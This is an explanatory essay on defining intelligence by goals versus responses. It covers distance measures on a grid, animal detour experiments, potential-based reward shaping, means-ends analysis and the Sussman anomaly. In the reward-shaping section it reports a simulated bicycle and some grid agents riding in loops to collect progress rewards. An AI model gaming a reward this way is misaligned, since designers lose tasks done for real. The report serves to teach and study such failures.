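# Defining intelligence: evaluating progress toward a goal versus responding to stimuli

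## Two ways to define intelligence

Psychologists, biologists and computer scientists have proposed dozens of definitions of intelligence. Under some definitions, a system is intelligent only if it works out whether its possible actions would bring it closer to a goal or take it further away. Others require only that the system respond suitably to stimuli, whatever produces the response. The choice of definition affects which animals and machines count as intelligent and whether anyone can tell by watching them.

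In *The Principles of Psychology*, first published in 1890, the American psychologist William James (1918) compared iron filings with Romeo. Filings fly toward a magnet, but if a card covers its poles, they press against the card and never go around it. Romeo also moves straight toward Juliet when nothing is in the way, but if a wall separates them, he climbs it or finds another way around. With the lover, James wrote, "it is the end which is fixed, the path may be modified indefinitely". He drew the same contrast between air bubbles and a frog under water. Bubbles that rise into an inverted jar stay trapped there, while a frog that is short of breath bumps against the glass, explores, swims back down and comes up outside the rim.

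James is now credited with a tidier definition. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (Pezzulo and Levin, 2026) starts from one it describes as "attributed to" him: "Intelligence is a fixed goal with variable means of achieving it." The Templeton Foundation's *Intelligence without a brain* quotes him as defining intelligence as "the ability to reach the same goal by different means". Neither wording appears in the chapter with the filings and the frog, and since the two differ, they seem to be paraphrases that came to be presented as quotations. They are reasonable paraphrases, but in that chapter James was offering a mark of "mentality", a sign that a mind is at work, to decide what his book should cover. He added that everyone uses the same test to tell an intelligent performance from a mechanical one, so it was a short step for others to turn his criterion into a definition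 of intelligence.

### Agents, policies and goals

An agent is a system that receives inputs from an environment and acts on it. The environment is whatever surrounds the agent and can affect it or be affected by it. A state is the situation at one moment, such as where the frog is, where the rim of the jar is, and how badly the frog needs air. A policy is the rule that determines which action follows which inputs, and it can take any physical form, such as nerves, chemistry, a computer program or a printed list. A goal is a state, or a set of states, for an agent to reach or maintain, such as the frog being in open air or a heated room being at 20 degrees.

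Many writers define "agent" more narrowly than this. Molina (2026), in *What is an intelligent system?*, a guide for engineers, describes an agent as something that observes its environment and acts to achieve its goals. This usage is common in artificial intelligence, but it assumes that an agent has goals, and definitions of intelligence disagree about whether goals are necessary. Under the broader definition, an agent may have no goal, and calling something an agent does not imply that it is intelligent.

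A goal also needs a source. Romeo has his own, and the passenger in Molina's self-driving car gives the car its goal by naming a destination. The iron filings have a goal only if an onlooker describes their attraction to the magnet as love. Thermostats are harder to classify. *John McCarthy's definition of intelligence*, a reader's notes on a 2020 commentary by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, contrasts a householder, who sees a thermostat as trying to hold a temperature, with a repairer, who sees it as a mechanism and gains nothing by saying it has a goal.

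### How often definitions mention a goal

*A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) groups 71 definitions under three headings. Counting the words in them gives a rough idea of who defines intelligence in terms of goals.

| Who proposed the definition | Definitions | Containing "goal" | Containing "goal", or "end", "objective" or "purposefully" in the same sense |
|---|---|---|---|
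| Dictionaries, encyclopedias and groups | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Psychologists | 35 | 2 | 5 |
| AI researchers | 18 | 9 | 10 |
| All | 71 | 11 | 15 |

Legg and Hutter collected the definitions they came across rather than a random sample, and they favour a goal-based definition themselves. Still, the gap between half of the AI researchers and two in thirty-five psychologists is too large to attribute to chance in what they collected.

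Part of the explanation is that psychologists have mostly used the word "adaptation". *Integrating Diverse Points of View on Intelligence* (2021) finds broad agreement, going back to a 1921 symposium, that the purpose of intelligence is adaptation to the environment. One contributor to that symposium, S. S. Colvin, called a person intelligent insofar as he has learned, or can learn, to adjust himself to his environment, but named no target state. Legg and Hutter argue in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) that there is still a target, because definitions repeatedly link intelligence to success or profit, and success implies some objective even when nobody specifies it.

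This is partly right, since adapting "adequately" requires a standard of adequacy. But the standard may belong entirely to the person who applies the definition. *Intelligence, Cognition, and Language of Green Plants* (2016) applies the summary at the end of Legg and Hutter's collection to wild plants. It makes fitness the goal, uses the number of seeds as a proxy, and concludes that the plants which cope best with competition and stress are the more intelligent ones. A biologist sets this goal and measures the plant against it, so the argument works even if nothing inside the plant keeps track of its seeds.

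In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Richard Sutton*, Sutton called having a goal the essence of intelligence and said that without goals "you're just a behaving system". His host, Dwarkesh Patel, answered that large language models, which produce text one fragment at a time, do have a goal, which is to predict the next fragment. Sutton denied that this was a goal. People who define intelligence by goals therefore still have to agree on what counts as a goal and whose goal it must be. In a comment on *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*, a reader points out that an intelligent servant is conceivable, and a servant's goals come from someone else.

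### Two questions, four kinds of definition

It is tempting to sort systems into the goal-directed and the reactive, as if every system had to be one or the other. The thermostat is awkward here. It holds a room near 20 degrees and brings the temperature back after someone opens a window, which sounds goal-directed. It also does nothing except switch the heating on below one reading and off above another, which is about as reactive as a device can get. Both descriptions are correct, because "goal-directed versus reactive" runs together two questions:

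- *The goal question.* Must the definition mention a goal?
- *The comparison question.* Must something inside the agent compare possible actions, by predicting what each would do to its distance from the goal?

A yes to the goal question does not imply a yes to the comparison question, as James's example of the frog under the jar shows. Perhaps the frog predicts that swimming down will lead it round the rim, or perhaps it swims at random whenever glass stops it, until it gets out. James writes that the frog "will restlessly explore the neighborhood" until it discovers the path, which fits random swimming at least as well as prediction. Yet he distinguishes intelligent agents from bubbles by saying that the idea of the end they have not yet reached helps to determine what they do. That is a claim about what happens inside the frog, and the escape alone does not establish it. He also refers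 to a "choice of means" but does not explain in the chapter what the choosing consists of.

A definition is an *evaluation definition* if the answer to both questions is yes. It requires the agent to compare actions by their predicted effect on its distance from a goal. In Legg and Hutter's collection, the psychologist J. P. Das comes close to this by defining intelligence as "the ability to plan and structure one's behavior with an end in view".

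Definitions that mention a goal but don't require comparing actions differ in whether they require anything else inside the agent. A system satisfies a *feedback definition* if it senses its deviation from a goal and acts to reduce it, whether or not it compares actions. In a current example, *Mind Everywhere*, Levin and Resnik (2026) follow James in defining intelligence as the capacity to achieve a goal by different means, and they allow low forms of it that need only persistence and plasticity. The agent they have in mind takes measurements, compares them with a setpoint (a target value) and tries to reduce the error.

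A *performance definition* scores how well an agent achieves goals, regardless of the mechanism. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel's version, also from Legg and Hutter's collection, is "Achieving complex goals in complex environments". Legg and Hutter's own definition, which they turned into a mathematical measure, is another example. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) criticizes definitions based on adaptation or reward because they seem to concern only the final outcome, and questions how an ability to adapt to the environment lets anyone decide on the next move in a chess game.

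If the answer to both questions is no, the definition is a *response definition*, which treats intelligence as having suitable responses to stimuli and requires neither a goal nor a comparison inside the agent. J. Peterson, one of the psychologists in the collection, called intelligence a biological mechanism that combines the effects of many stimuli into a somewhat unified effect in behaviour. The psychologist Edward Thorndike's better-known definition, in terms of good responses, is also of this kind.

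The missing combination is comparison without a goal. An agent needs a standard to compare two actions, and the states that standard favours serve as a goal. A definition that required comparison would therefore be an evaluation definition even if it never used the word "goal". L. L. Thurstone came close to writing one. His account in the collection describes holding back an instinctive adjustment, revising it in the light of "imaginally experienced trial and error", and then carrying out the revised version to one's own advantage. Trying actions out in imagination is a form of comparison, but the account never uses the word "goal", and the count in the table does not include it.

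Definitions do not always fit clearly into one kind, and changing a single verb can change how they are classified. In Legg and Hutter's collection, the engineer J. S. Albus defines intelligence as the ability to "act appropriately" under uncertainty, where appropriate action is whatever raises the probability of success. An agent could meet this definition without weighing alternatives, if its design happened to produce such actions. Molina summarises the same definition as the ability to "select actions" that raise the probability of success, which seems to describe an internal process. *Defining and Explorting the Intelligence Space* (2023) has the same ambiguity. It defines "immediate intelligence" as what the mind of a rational agent yields, and says that such an agent "chooses the best actions" given its sensations, memories and goals. This is an evaluation definition if choosing means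 weighing actions against each other, but it is much closer to a performance definition if choosing means only that the agent produces the best action.

### What hangs on the choice

Levin and Resnik are willing to call a household thermostat an agent. It corrects errors, but someone else sets its target temperature, and it doesn't test either of its two actions before choosing one. Whether it is also intelligent depends on how much error correction alone counts toward intelligence.

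Pezzulo and Levin place a bacterium that tracks the local concentration of sugar near the small end of a continuum, and humans, who may work to stabilise food prices over the coming century, towards the other end. Pezzulo and Levin can put both on one continuum because they define a goal as a preferred state toward which a system navigates, whether or not the system knows it has one. Someone who holds an evaluation definition would ask whether anything in the cell predicts where a change of direction would lead.

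A digger wasp stocks a burrow with prey and lays an egg on it, a long series of acts with an obviously useful result. That usefulness does not show whether the result guides the wasp's steps or each step merely triggers the next. James gave plant growth and animal digestion as examples of useful processes that most people attribute to automatic machinery.

Chess programs show the difference most clearly because their workings can be inspected. One program looks ahead by trying each move on an internal copy of the board and comparing the resulting positions. Another might go straight from the position to a move without looking ahead. In both cases the designer supplied the goal of winning. If the two programs played the same move in every position, they would have to receive the same score under a performance definition, but under an evaluation definition one could count as intelligent and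 the other not.

This raises the question of whether intelligence can be judged from behaviour. Molina sees a practical advantage in goal-based definitions because they can be checked objectively from the outside and avoid the parts of the mind that nobody understands well. He also warns against judging a system by its components. Calling a system intelligent because it uses AI methods is circular, since those methods are named for their aim of producing intelligent behaviour. The warning is sound, but it does not apply to evaluation definitions, which require a process regardless of which components carry it out. The practical difficulty with evaluation definitions is finding out whether that process is present.

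James illustrates the difficulty with a man hurrying to catch a train. The man's legs speed up at the conductor's call, his hands shoot out when he stumbles, and his eyelids close on a cinder. An observer who saw only the movements might be unable to tell which ones the man willed, because they all suit the situation. Physiologists of the time addressed this problem by altering the body and checking whether the movements still achieved the useful result. When they put acid on the right knee of a headless frog, the right foot wiped it off. When they amputated that foot, the left foot often wiped off the acid instead. Two of the physiologists, Pflüger and Lewes, concluded that the leg had moved in order to wipe off the acid, since a fixed mechanism that moved the right leg would not move the left one when the right foot was missing.

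That does not quite follow, because the spinal cord might hold a second reflex that starts when the irritation continues. The left foot would then arrive on time without anything having compared actions. In his next chapter, James himself compares the regularity of these defensive movements to that of a jumping-jack, and credits the cord with arrangements of cells and fibres that turn irritation of the skin into defence. Levin and Resnik, who also disturb a system and watch what it does, concede that detecting agency this way is fallible and depends on the observer. To rule out a second reflex, an experimenter has to find a disturbance for which neither evolution, nor training, nor a designer could have prepared a response.

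## Measuring distance from a goal

Evaluation definitions do not specify how an agent should measure its distance from a goal, and two sensible measures can lead to opposite actions in the same situation.

### A wall on a grid

An agent stands at (2,3) on a 5×5 grid, in the second column from the left and the third row from the bottom. Its designer has given it the goal of reaching (4,3), but a wall fills (3,2), (3,3) and (3,4). At each step the agent can stay where it is or move one square up, down, left or right, and every step counts as 1.

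*Straight-line distance* is how far apart two states are if one ignores obstacles. On a grid it is the number of columns plus the number of rows between two squares, so the agent is 2 away from its goal. *Path distance* is the least total cost of actions that lead from a state to the goal. Here it is 6, because the agent has to go round one end of the wall. The path distance from each square is:

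| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Row 4 | 6 | 5 | wall | 1 | 2 |
| Row 3 | 7 | 6 (agent) | wall | 0 (goal) | 1 |
| Row 2 | 6 | 5 | wall | 1 | 2 |
| Row 1 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

These numbers are assigned by working backwards from the goal. The goal gets 0, each free square next to it gets 1, each unnumbered free square next to those gets 2, and so on. Nearly all the work goes into numbering the squares, since the agent then only has to keep stepping to a lower number to reach the goal.

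The agent's options at (2,3) look like this:

| Action | Resulting square | Straight-line distance | Path distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay, or push right against the wall | (2,3) | 2 | 6 |
| Left | (1,3) | 3 | 7 |
| Up | (2,4) | 3 | 5 |
| Down | (2,2) | 3 | 5 |

Every move to another square raises the straight-line distance to 3, so an agent that follows this measure never leaves its square. If the rules forced it to change squares, it would step away and return on the next move. An agent that follows path distance goes up or down and reaches the goal after six steps. Its straight-line distance rises from 2 to 4 before falling.

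Both agents compare actions by their predicted effect on a distance from the goal, so both satisfy an evaluation definition as worded, even though one never reaches it. James's iron filings get stuck against the card in much the same way, but without comparing anything. Means-ends analysis, an early AI method that picks actions to reduce the difference between the current state and the goal, can also get stuck this way if it measures the difference badly.

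It is reasonable to require that an agent's measure of distance change when the agent learns of an obstacle. Requiring exact path distances would be too strict, because nobody knows those outside small puzzles. Romeo in an unfamiliar town, for example, has to guess which street leads round the wall.

### Detours as a criterion of intelligence

The psychologist Wolfgang Köhler studied this kind of problem in his research with chimpanzees on Tenerife from 1913 to 1917. In *The Mentality of Apes*, Köhler (1925) observed that people call an animal's behaviour intelligent when something blocks the obvious course to its objective and it takes a roundabout path, but not when it takes a direct route that comes naturally to it. He used this as a working criterion rather than a definition, since "clear definitions have no place at the beginning of sciences founded on experience".

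Chimpanzees walked or climbed round simple obstacles so readily that Köhler turned to other animals to see what makes a detour hard. He led a dog into a blind alley and put food on the far side of the railing at its end. She hesitated briefly, then turned round and ran out of the alley to the food in one smooth curve. When he later dropped the food just outside a wire fence, directly in front of her, she stood pushing her nose against the wire. The way round was still open, and the main change was that the food was now very close in a straight line. A girl of fifteen months pushed at the partition, looked along the alley, laughed and trotted round.

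Hens did much worse. The ones Köhler watched rushed up and down in front of the wire and managed a detour only when it did not begin by leading away from the food. The straight-line agent on the grid has a similar limitation. But the hens kept moving, and their zigzags sometimes took them to a spot from which the rest of the route was easy.

An animal can get round an obstacle by luck. Köhler thought an observer could tell a real solution from a lucky one, because a real solution is one continuous run, often after a pause and a sudden turn, while a lucky one is a string of separate movements in different directions. A continuous run is decent evidence against aimless wandering, but a well-practised habit is smooth too. His variations on the task are more persuasive evidence against habit. When he hung a swinging basket of fruit that came within reach only briefly on each pass, chimpanzees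 climbed to the place it would pass and waited there. If he changed the place, they went to the new one instead of the one that had worked before.

He also threw a banana out of a high window while the chimpanzee Sultan watched, then closed the shutter. Sultan could see neither the banana nor most of the way to it, yet he went straight through the door, along the corridor and out to the ground below the window. The dog solved a similar problem. Neither animal could have worked out the route from what it could see, so each must have used something it had learned about the building.

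### What later detour experiments found

When Kabadayi, Bobrowicz and Osvath reviewed the field in *The detour paradigm in animal cognition* (2017), there were at least 127 detour studies on at least 96 species. Köhler's observation about the near food has held up well. Chickens, toads, macaques and human infants all find it easier to go round a barrier when the goal is further away. Several species also do better with an opaque barrier than with an otherwise identical transparent one.

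The effect of transparency makes it hard to use detours as a direct test of whether an animal can work out path distance. The route is the same length whether the barrier is transparent or opaque, so an animal that takes it only when the food is out of sight presumably knows the route but cannot stop itself from reaching straight for food it can see. Many researchers therefore now treat detours around transparent barriers as tests of inhibition. However, an animal that has never encountered glass may fail because it does not know that glass is solid.

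In one standard version of the detour task, an animal must take food from the open end of a transparent cylinder without bumping into its side. A comparison of 36 species found that great apes did best and that scores rose with absolute brain size. Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws later scored about as well as the apes, despite having far smaller brains. Parrots, which have about as many neurons as corvids in the relevant part of the brain, did poorly. A species' way of life also matters. *A Detour Task in Four Species of Fishes* describes an experiment in which dogs and squirrels had to go round a pole to reach a bowl of food. The dogs pulled at the leash and whimpered, and some fell asleep, while the squirrels, which routinely make detours between branches, solved the task at once.

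Experiments that hide the goal during the detour are better tests of route planning. Octopuses saw food behind a barrier, then had to enter an opaque corridor and choose between two exits. They chose correctly in about three-quarters of trials. Jumping spiders picked the pole that led to their prey when they could no longer see the prey. But a correct choice does not show how the animal made it. Kabadayi and colleagues report a robot version of an experiment in which chicks had to turn away from the goal and choose among four compartments, two of which led to it. Of 24 robots, 22 chose correctly, about as well as the chicks, with no map and no internal record of where the goal was.

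Practice is a further complication, because an animal may keep taking a familiar route after a shorter one becomes available. Over a century ago, Edward Thorndike made chickens use a detour 75 to 80 times and then opened a shortcut, which they tended to ignore.

### The mathematics of path distance

Suppose each action that takes an agent from one state to another has a nonnegative cost. The path distance d(s, g) from state s to goal g is then the smallest total cost of any sequence of actions that leads from s to g. If no such sequence exists, the distance is infinite. The distance from a state to itself is 0.

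Path distance obeys the *triangle inequality*, d(a, c) ≤ d(a, b) + d(b, c), because going to b and then on to c is one way of getting from a to c, and the shortest path cannot be longer than that. On the grid, a trip from (2,3) to the goal by way of (1,3) has length 1 + 7 = 8, while the shortest path has length 6.

Path distance can depend on direction. If the wall square (3,3) became a one-way door that opened only from right to left, the distance from (4,3) to (2,3) would be 2, but the distance from (2,3) to (4,3) would still be 6. The same asymmetry occurs when a hill is harder to climb than to descend, a ratchet turns only one way, or an egg can be broken but not restored. Mathematicians call a distance that obeys the triangle inequality but can differ by direction a *quasimetric*.

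Path distance also appears in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn from rewards. A *value function* gives the total reward that an agent can expect from a state s if it acts as well as possible, and a *goal-conditioned* value function takes the goal g as a second input. If the agent receives a reward of −1 for each step until it reaches the goal, the best total it can get is minus the number of steps on the shortest route, so V(s; g) = −d(s, g). At (2,3) the value is −6, and choosing the action that leads to the highest value is the same as choosing the one that leads to the shortest path distance.

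Wang, Torralba and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning*, prove that the best value function of any such problem, taken over all goals, is a quasimetric with its sign reversed, and that every quasimetric corresponds to some problem in this way. They also use the result to learn distances from recorded steps, assuming that actions have predictable results. Their method lets no single step count as longer than its cost and otherwise pushes all states as far apart as possible. They compare this to pulling apart two objects joined by several chains. The objects stop when the shortest chain is taut, and the gap between them then equals the length of that chain. In a simulation of a car on a hill, where gravity makes the distance between two states depend heavily on the direction of travel, theirs was the only tested method that accurately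 recovered the true distances both for a single goal and for many.

### Paying an agent for progress

An agent that receives a reward only on arrival may wander for a long time before it learns anything. Rewarding progress along the way is the obvious remedy, but it can go badly wrong. Klassen's 2016 slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describe a simulated bicycle whose designers rewarded it for riding towards a goal but forgot to penalise it for riding away. It learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, collecting the reward on the half of each lap that led towards the goal.

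Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell gave the standard solution in 1999. Their method assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the agent's reward when it moves from s to s′. The discount factor γ, which is at most 1, is the number by which the agent multiplies a reward for each step of delay. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that adding this term leaves the best policies unchanged, and Klassen's slides set out the proof.

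With γ = 1, the additions along a path cancel except for the potentials at its two ends. Going from s₀ to s₁ to s₂ adds Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) and then Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁), which sum to Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₀). Every path from the same start to the goal therefore adds the same total, and a loop that returns to its start adds nothing. With γ below 1, the intermediate terms still cancel once each addition is discounted.

If the potential is minus the distance from the goal, Φ = −d, and γ stays at 1, the addition becomes d(s) − d(s′), the reduction in distance. On the grid, if d is straight-line distance, an agent that walks round the wall collects −1, −1, +1, +1, +1 and +1, a total of 2. If d is path distance, it collects +1 six times, a total of 6. In each case the total equals the starting distance for every route to the goal, so neither measure changes which route is best.

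With γ = 1, the theorem assumes that every policy eventually reaches an end state. An agent that can stand still forever breaks this assumption, although on the grid the endless step penalties would make standing still the worst policy. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that in tasks that end, designers normally set the potential to 0 at every end state, a rule from later work. It also states the converse, that if a designer knows nothing further about the environment, additions of this form are essentially the only ones based on single transitions that are sure to preserve the best policies.

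*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out that the theorem's guarantee holds whether or not the potential is correct. It would hold even with a random number on each square, so the theorem doesn't support any particular measure of distance. The measure does affect how an agent behaves before it has learned the best policy. At (2,3), path distance makes the immediate reward for going up or down 0 (−1 for the step and +1 for progress) and the reward for standing still −1, so an agent that looks one step ahead already goes the right way. With straight-line distance, the same moves earn −2, so standing still looks better. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that shaping of this kind has the same effect on learning as starting the agent with the potential as its first estimate of value, which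 experience can then correct.

Experiments can measure how much a bad guess harms learning. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) trained agents on 9×9 grids crossed by a line of lava with one gap. The agents saw only the squares near them, while the designers computed the distances from a full map. Each row below averages ten runs with the wider of two fields of view. The learning score is the area under the curve of success over training, with a maximum of 1.

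| Added reward | Learning score | Final success rate | Share of early episodes that ended in lava |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.23 |
| Straight-line distance | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Path distance | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.29 |

Straight-line distance here means geometric distance, not rows plus columns. The advantage of path distance over no added reward was only just statistically significant with this field of view, but it was clearer with the narrower one. Straight-line distance gave no detectable benefit with either. Khabibullaev and Dandekar also tried a bonus that rewarded each move toward the goal without penalizing moves away from it. None of the 20 agents that received it learned the task, and they went round in loops as the bicycle did.

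Path distance did not always help. On grids with an ordinary wall in place of the lava, agents did well without any added reward, and three of the ten path-distance runs with the narrow view never learned. Nobody has explained those failures yet.

### Chance, dead ends and more than one goal

If actions have uncertain results, no single number of steps separates a state from the goal, so the usual measure is the expected number of steps under the best policy. In one of the grids that Ng, Harada and Russell used, a move went the intended way 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. They estimated the remaining steps by dividing the straight-line distance to the goal by 0.8, so a distance of eight squares became about ten expected steps. This was reasonable because their grid had no walls.

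Expected cost cannot rank actions when every available action carries some chance of never reaching the goal, because the expectation is then infinite for all of them, including those that nearly always work. One solution is to give a reward of 1 on arrival and discount it by a factor γ for each step taken. With γ = 0.9, a route that is certain to reach the goal in six steps is worth 0.9⁶, or about 0.53. A two-step route that works half the time and otherwise leads nowhere is worth 0.5 × 0.81, or about 0.41, so the agent takes the longer route. If the risky route works 70% of the time, its value rises to about 0.57 and the agent chooses it instead. The success rate at which the agent switches depends on γ, and the goal itself does not determine γ.

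When an agent cannot reach the goal, path distance is infinite from everywhere the agent can go. If the wall on the grid ran from top to bottom, an agent on the left could not use path distance to choose between any two squares. Straight-line distance would still be finite and would lead the agent to the wall. That may be sensible if getting near the goal has some value, but the goal would then be to get close to (4,3) rather than to reach it.

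An agent can avoid dead ends such as lava, from which the goal is infinitely far away. Reward shaping gives every end state a potential of 0, so stepping into lava earns the same bonus as stepping into the goal from the same square would. Halfway along the route in the experiment above, stepping into lava earned about +0.5 under straight-line distance, while the best step towards the goal earned about +0.12. The theorem still holds because the shaping bonuses have equal sums over the whole episode and the task's own reward still favours the goal. Khabibullaev and Dandekar predicted from the lava bonus that shaping would increase deaths early in training, and it did.

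Some goals are never finished. *Locality of goals*, an essay on what it means for a system to be directed at a goal, contrasts wanting an ice cream, which ends when one has eaten it, with wanting lasting world peace. In *Quantifying the progress of goals in intelligent agents*, Harland, Thangarajah and Yorke-Smith (2022) call the first kind an achievement goal and the second a maintenance goal. Their example of a maintenance goal is a Mars rover always keeping enough charge to drive back to its base. As long as it has enough, its distance from the goal is 0, and most actions leave it there. Comparing distances one step ahead therefore doesn't help the rover choose between actions until its charge is too low, when it may already be stranded. An agent with a maintenance goal has to look further ahead and compare actions by whether they will lead to a violation later, or by how long it will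 last. Harland and colleagues do this by estimating the resources that each plan will use.

Competing goals raise a different problem. Suppose the agent at (2,3) has a second goal at (1,3), one square to its left. Its path distances to the two goals are 6 and 1, which add up to 7. If it moves left, they become 7 and 0, and if it moves up or down, they become 5 and 2, so the total is 7 whatever it does. Giving one goal even slightly more weight would break the tie, but the distances don't determine which goal should get it.

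If the agent only has to visit both squares at some point, the goals don't conflict. Klassen's slides include a grid where the agent must collect numbered flags in order, and the state records which flags it already has. Similarly, a larger set of states could record which squares the agent has visited, making "both squares visited" a single goal. That goal is 8 steps away, 1 to the left and then 7 back round the wall. Goals that exclude each other need an external ranking. Harland and colleagues suggest that an agent might favour the goal closest to completion, or do the opposite for fairness, and that it makes sense to drop an achievement goal that would cause a maintenance goal to fail.

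### Can a distance be invented for any behaviour?

Measuring progress toward a goal is meaningless if we choose the goal and the distances after watching the system. We can record the states any system passes through, call the last one its goal, and set each recorded state's distance to the number of steps that were left, with some larger number for every other state. The system will then have reduced its distance from its goal at every step. By this method, a stone that rolls into a ditch had the ditch as its goal, and the agent stuck behind the wall had (2,3) as its goal and reached it immediately.

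The mathematics does little to prevent this when there is only one goal. Wang and colleagues note that any function can be the value function for a single goal, because every assignment of numbers to states fits some decision problem. The recipe fails if a system returns to an earlier state, since that state's number cannot be lower the second time, so it would not work on the circling bicycle. But the inventor can include the time in the state, and then no state ever recurs.

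With many goals, there is less freedom in choosing a distance measure, because the distances between all pairs of states must together satisfy the triangle inequality. Once someone has fixed the states, the available actions and how much each action adds to a path's length, path distance has exactly one value for each pair of states, and only the choice of goal remains open.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett, whom *Locality of goals* quotes at length, pointed out that the mechanism that regulates a room's temperature could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if someone attached it to different inputs and outputs, since nothing inside it refers to heat. Dennett thought that the more a system can sense and do, the fewer interpretations will fit it, though he did not think the number ever has to fall to one in principle.

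Observers can answer most of the objection by fixing the goal and the measure before they watch, because their claim can then turn out to be false. Suppose one observer says that the stuck agent is trying to minimise its straight-line distance from (4,3), and another says that its goal is to be at (2,3). Both descriptions fit everything it has done so far. If somebody removes the wall square at (3,3), the first observer must predict that the agent will walk through the gap, and the second that it will stay. Köhler committed himself in the same way when he took the food as the goal and the distance the animal had to walk as the measure, so it was possible for his hens to fail, and some did.

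An experimenter who fixes a goal in advance can still choose the wrong one. Köhler tied a string to a piece of food and laid the free end within reach of a young chimpanzee, Koko. Koko glanced at the food and turned away. After someone directed him back to it, he pulled the food in, looked it over and threw it away.

Definitions based on evaluation are less vulnerable to invented distances, because they require some part of the agent to compare its situation with the goal. We can invent a distance for the stone, but no part of the stone predicts where it will roll. Researchers looking for this comparison inside a complicated system should still say beforehand which quantity they expect to find, because with enough internal variables, some combination will decrease whenever the system acts and could be mistaken for distance from a goal.

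## Choosing actions by predicting their effect on the distance

A measure of distance only matters once an agent uses it to choose between actions. The most direct way to do that is a loop:

1. Observe the current state.
2. List the available actions.
3. Predict the state that each action would lead to.
4. Estimate how far each predicted state is from the goal.
5. Choose the action with the smallest estimate and carry it out.
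6. Go back to step 1.

Let f(s, a) be the state the agent predicts will follow if it takes action a in state s. The agent chooses the action a that makes d(f(s, a), g) smallest, where g is the goal and d is the agent's measure of distance.

### What the agent must contain

To observe, an agent needs sensors and some internal record of the state. It also needs a list of actions, or a way to generate candidates if the list is too long. Step 3 requires a *world model*, which is anything that lets the agent predict the state an action would lead to. This may be a map, a physics simulator, a neural network, or a rule such as "moving right adds one to the column number unless there is a wall". Step 4 requires a representation of the goal and a way to measure distance from it. Step 5 requires the agent to keep its estimates long enough to compare them. An agent that predicts the outcome of one action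 and then performs it whatever the prediction has a world model but hasn't evaluated anything.

Without a world model, an agent can still try an action, check whether the distance shrank, and go back if it didn't. But this fails for actions that can't be undone, such as walking off a cliff, because the agent learns that they are bad only by taking them. An agent that can predict the effect of such an action can reject it without ever having tried it.

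Albus (1991), in *Outline for a Theory of Intelligence*, built the same loop into a design for robots, some version of which had already run in laboratories, factories and undersea vehicles. One module proposes plans, a world model predicts their results, and a third module assigns each result a value. The first module then selects the plan with the highest value. Albus distinguished between using the world model to answer "What is?" questions and using it to answer "What if?" questions. A record of where things are is enough to answer the first kind, but the loop depends on the second because it compares states that do not exist yet.

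### Means-ends analysis

Predicting the effect of every possible action is wasteful when most are irrelevant to the goal. In the late 1950s, Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote the General Problem Solver (GPS), a program that compares the current state with a goal supplied by the user, picks out the most important difference, and uses a table to find actions that can reduce it. Newell and Simon called actions *operators* and the method *means-ends analysis*.

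Often the operator will not work yet because some condition for using it does not hold. GPS then makes that condition a subgoal and applies the same method to it. Suppose a traveller has this table:

| Difference | Operator | Condition for using it |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds of kilometres away | Take a train | Be at a station |
| A few kilometres away | Drive | Be at the car |
| A few hundred metres away | Walk | None |

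She is at home and wants to be in a city 400 kilometres away. The table gives the train for that distance, but she is not at a station, so getting to the station becomes a subgoal. The station is five kilometres away, so the table gives driving, but her car is at the end of the street. Getting to the car becomes another subgoal, and the table gives walking, which she can do at once. She walks to the car, drives to the station and takes the train.

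The car may well be in the opposite direction from the city, but she still walks to it because she is then measuring her distance from the car. Subgoals can therefore let an agent make some detours that it couldn't make if it measured every step against the final goal.

GPS does predict, since it applies operators to an internal description of the state and checks which differences remain. But its table works like a list of responses, giving an operator for each difference. GPS's designers had already worked out which operators reduce which differences. STRIPS, a later planner from the Stanford Research Institute, did more of this work itself. It found the relevant operators by inspecting descriptions of what each one changes, so it did not need a table.

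### The Sussman anomaly

Means-ends analysis works well if an agent can remove differences one at a time. The Sussman anomaly, a puzzle named after the computer scientist Gerald Sussman, shows what happens when it can't. Blocks A and B stand on a table, and block C sits on A. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. Each move puts a block with nothing on top of it onto the table or onto another such block.

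The goal has two conditions, A on B and B on C, and an obvious measure of distance is the number of conditions still unmet. At the start this is two, and the shortest solution takes three moves. There are three possible first moves:

| First move | Unmet conditions afterwards | Moves still needed |
|---|---|---|
| B onto C | 1 | 4 |
| C onto B | 2 | 3 |
| C onto the table | 2 | 2 |

Putting B on C is the only move that reduces the count, so an agent that follows the count makes that move first. This leaves A at the bottom of a stack of three, and the agent has to take B off again to free it. That would raise the count back to two, so the agent either stops or, if it has to keep moving, takes B off and puts it back forever. The right first move is to put C on the table, which leaves the count at two. The agent can then put B on C and A on B. The count fails here in the same way that straight-line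 distance failed for the agent behind the wall.

Treating each condition as a separate subgoal does not solve the problem either. Suppose the agent first tries to get A onto B. It has to clear A, so it puts C on the table, which is the right move. But then it puts A on B, which covers the block it needs to move next. It has to take A off, put B on C and put A back, making five moves in all. If it first tries to get B onto C, it takes seven. The three-move solution requires the agent to start on one condition, switch to the other, and then return to the first.

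A better measure would fix this by counting unfinished blocks. A block is finished only if it and every block beneath it are in their final places. At the start, all three blocks are unfinished. Putting C on the table reduces the count to two, but putting B on C while C is still on A leaves it at three. An agent that tries to reduce this count solves the puzzle in three moves, looking only one move ahead. But someone who understands towers of blocks had to invent the measure, and it doesn't help with other goals, such as catching a train.

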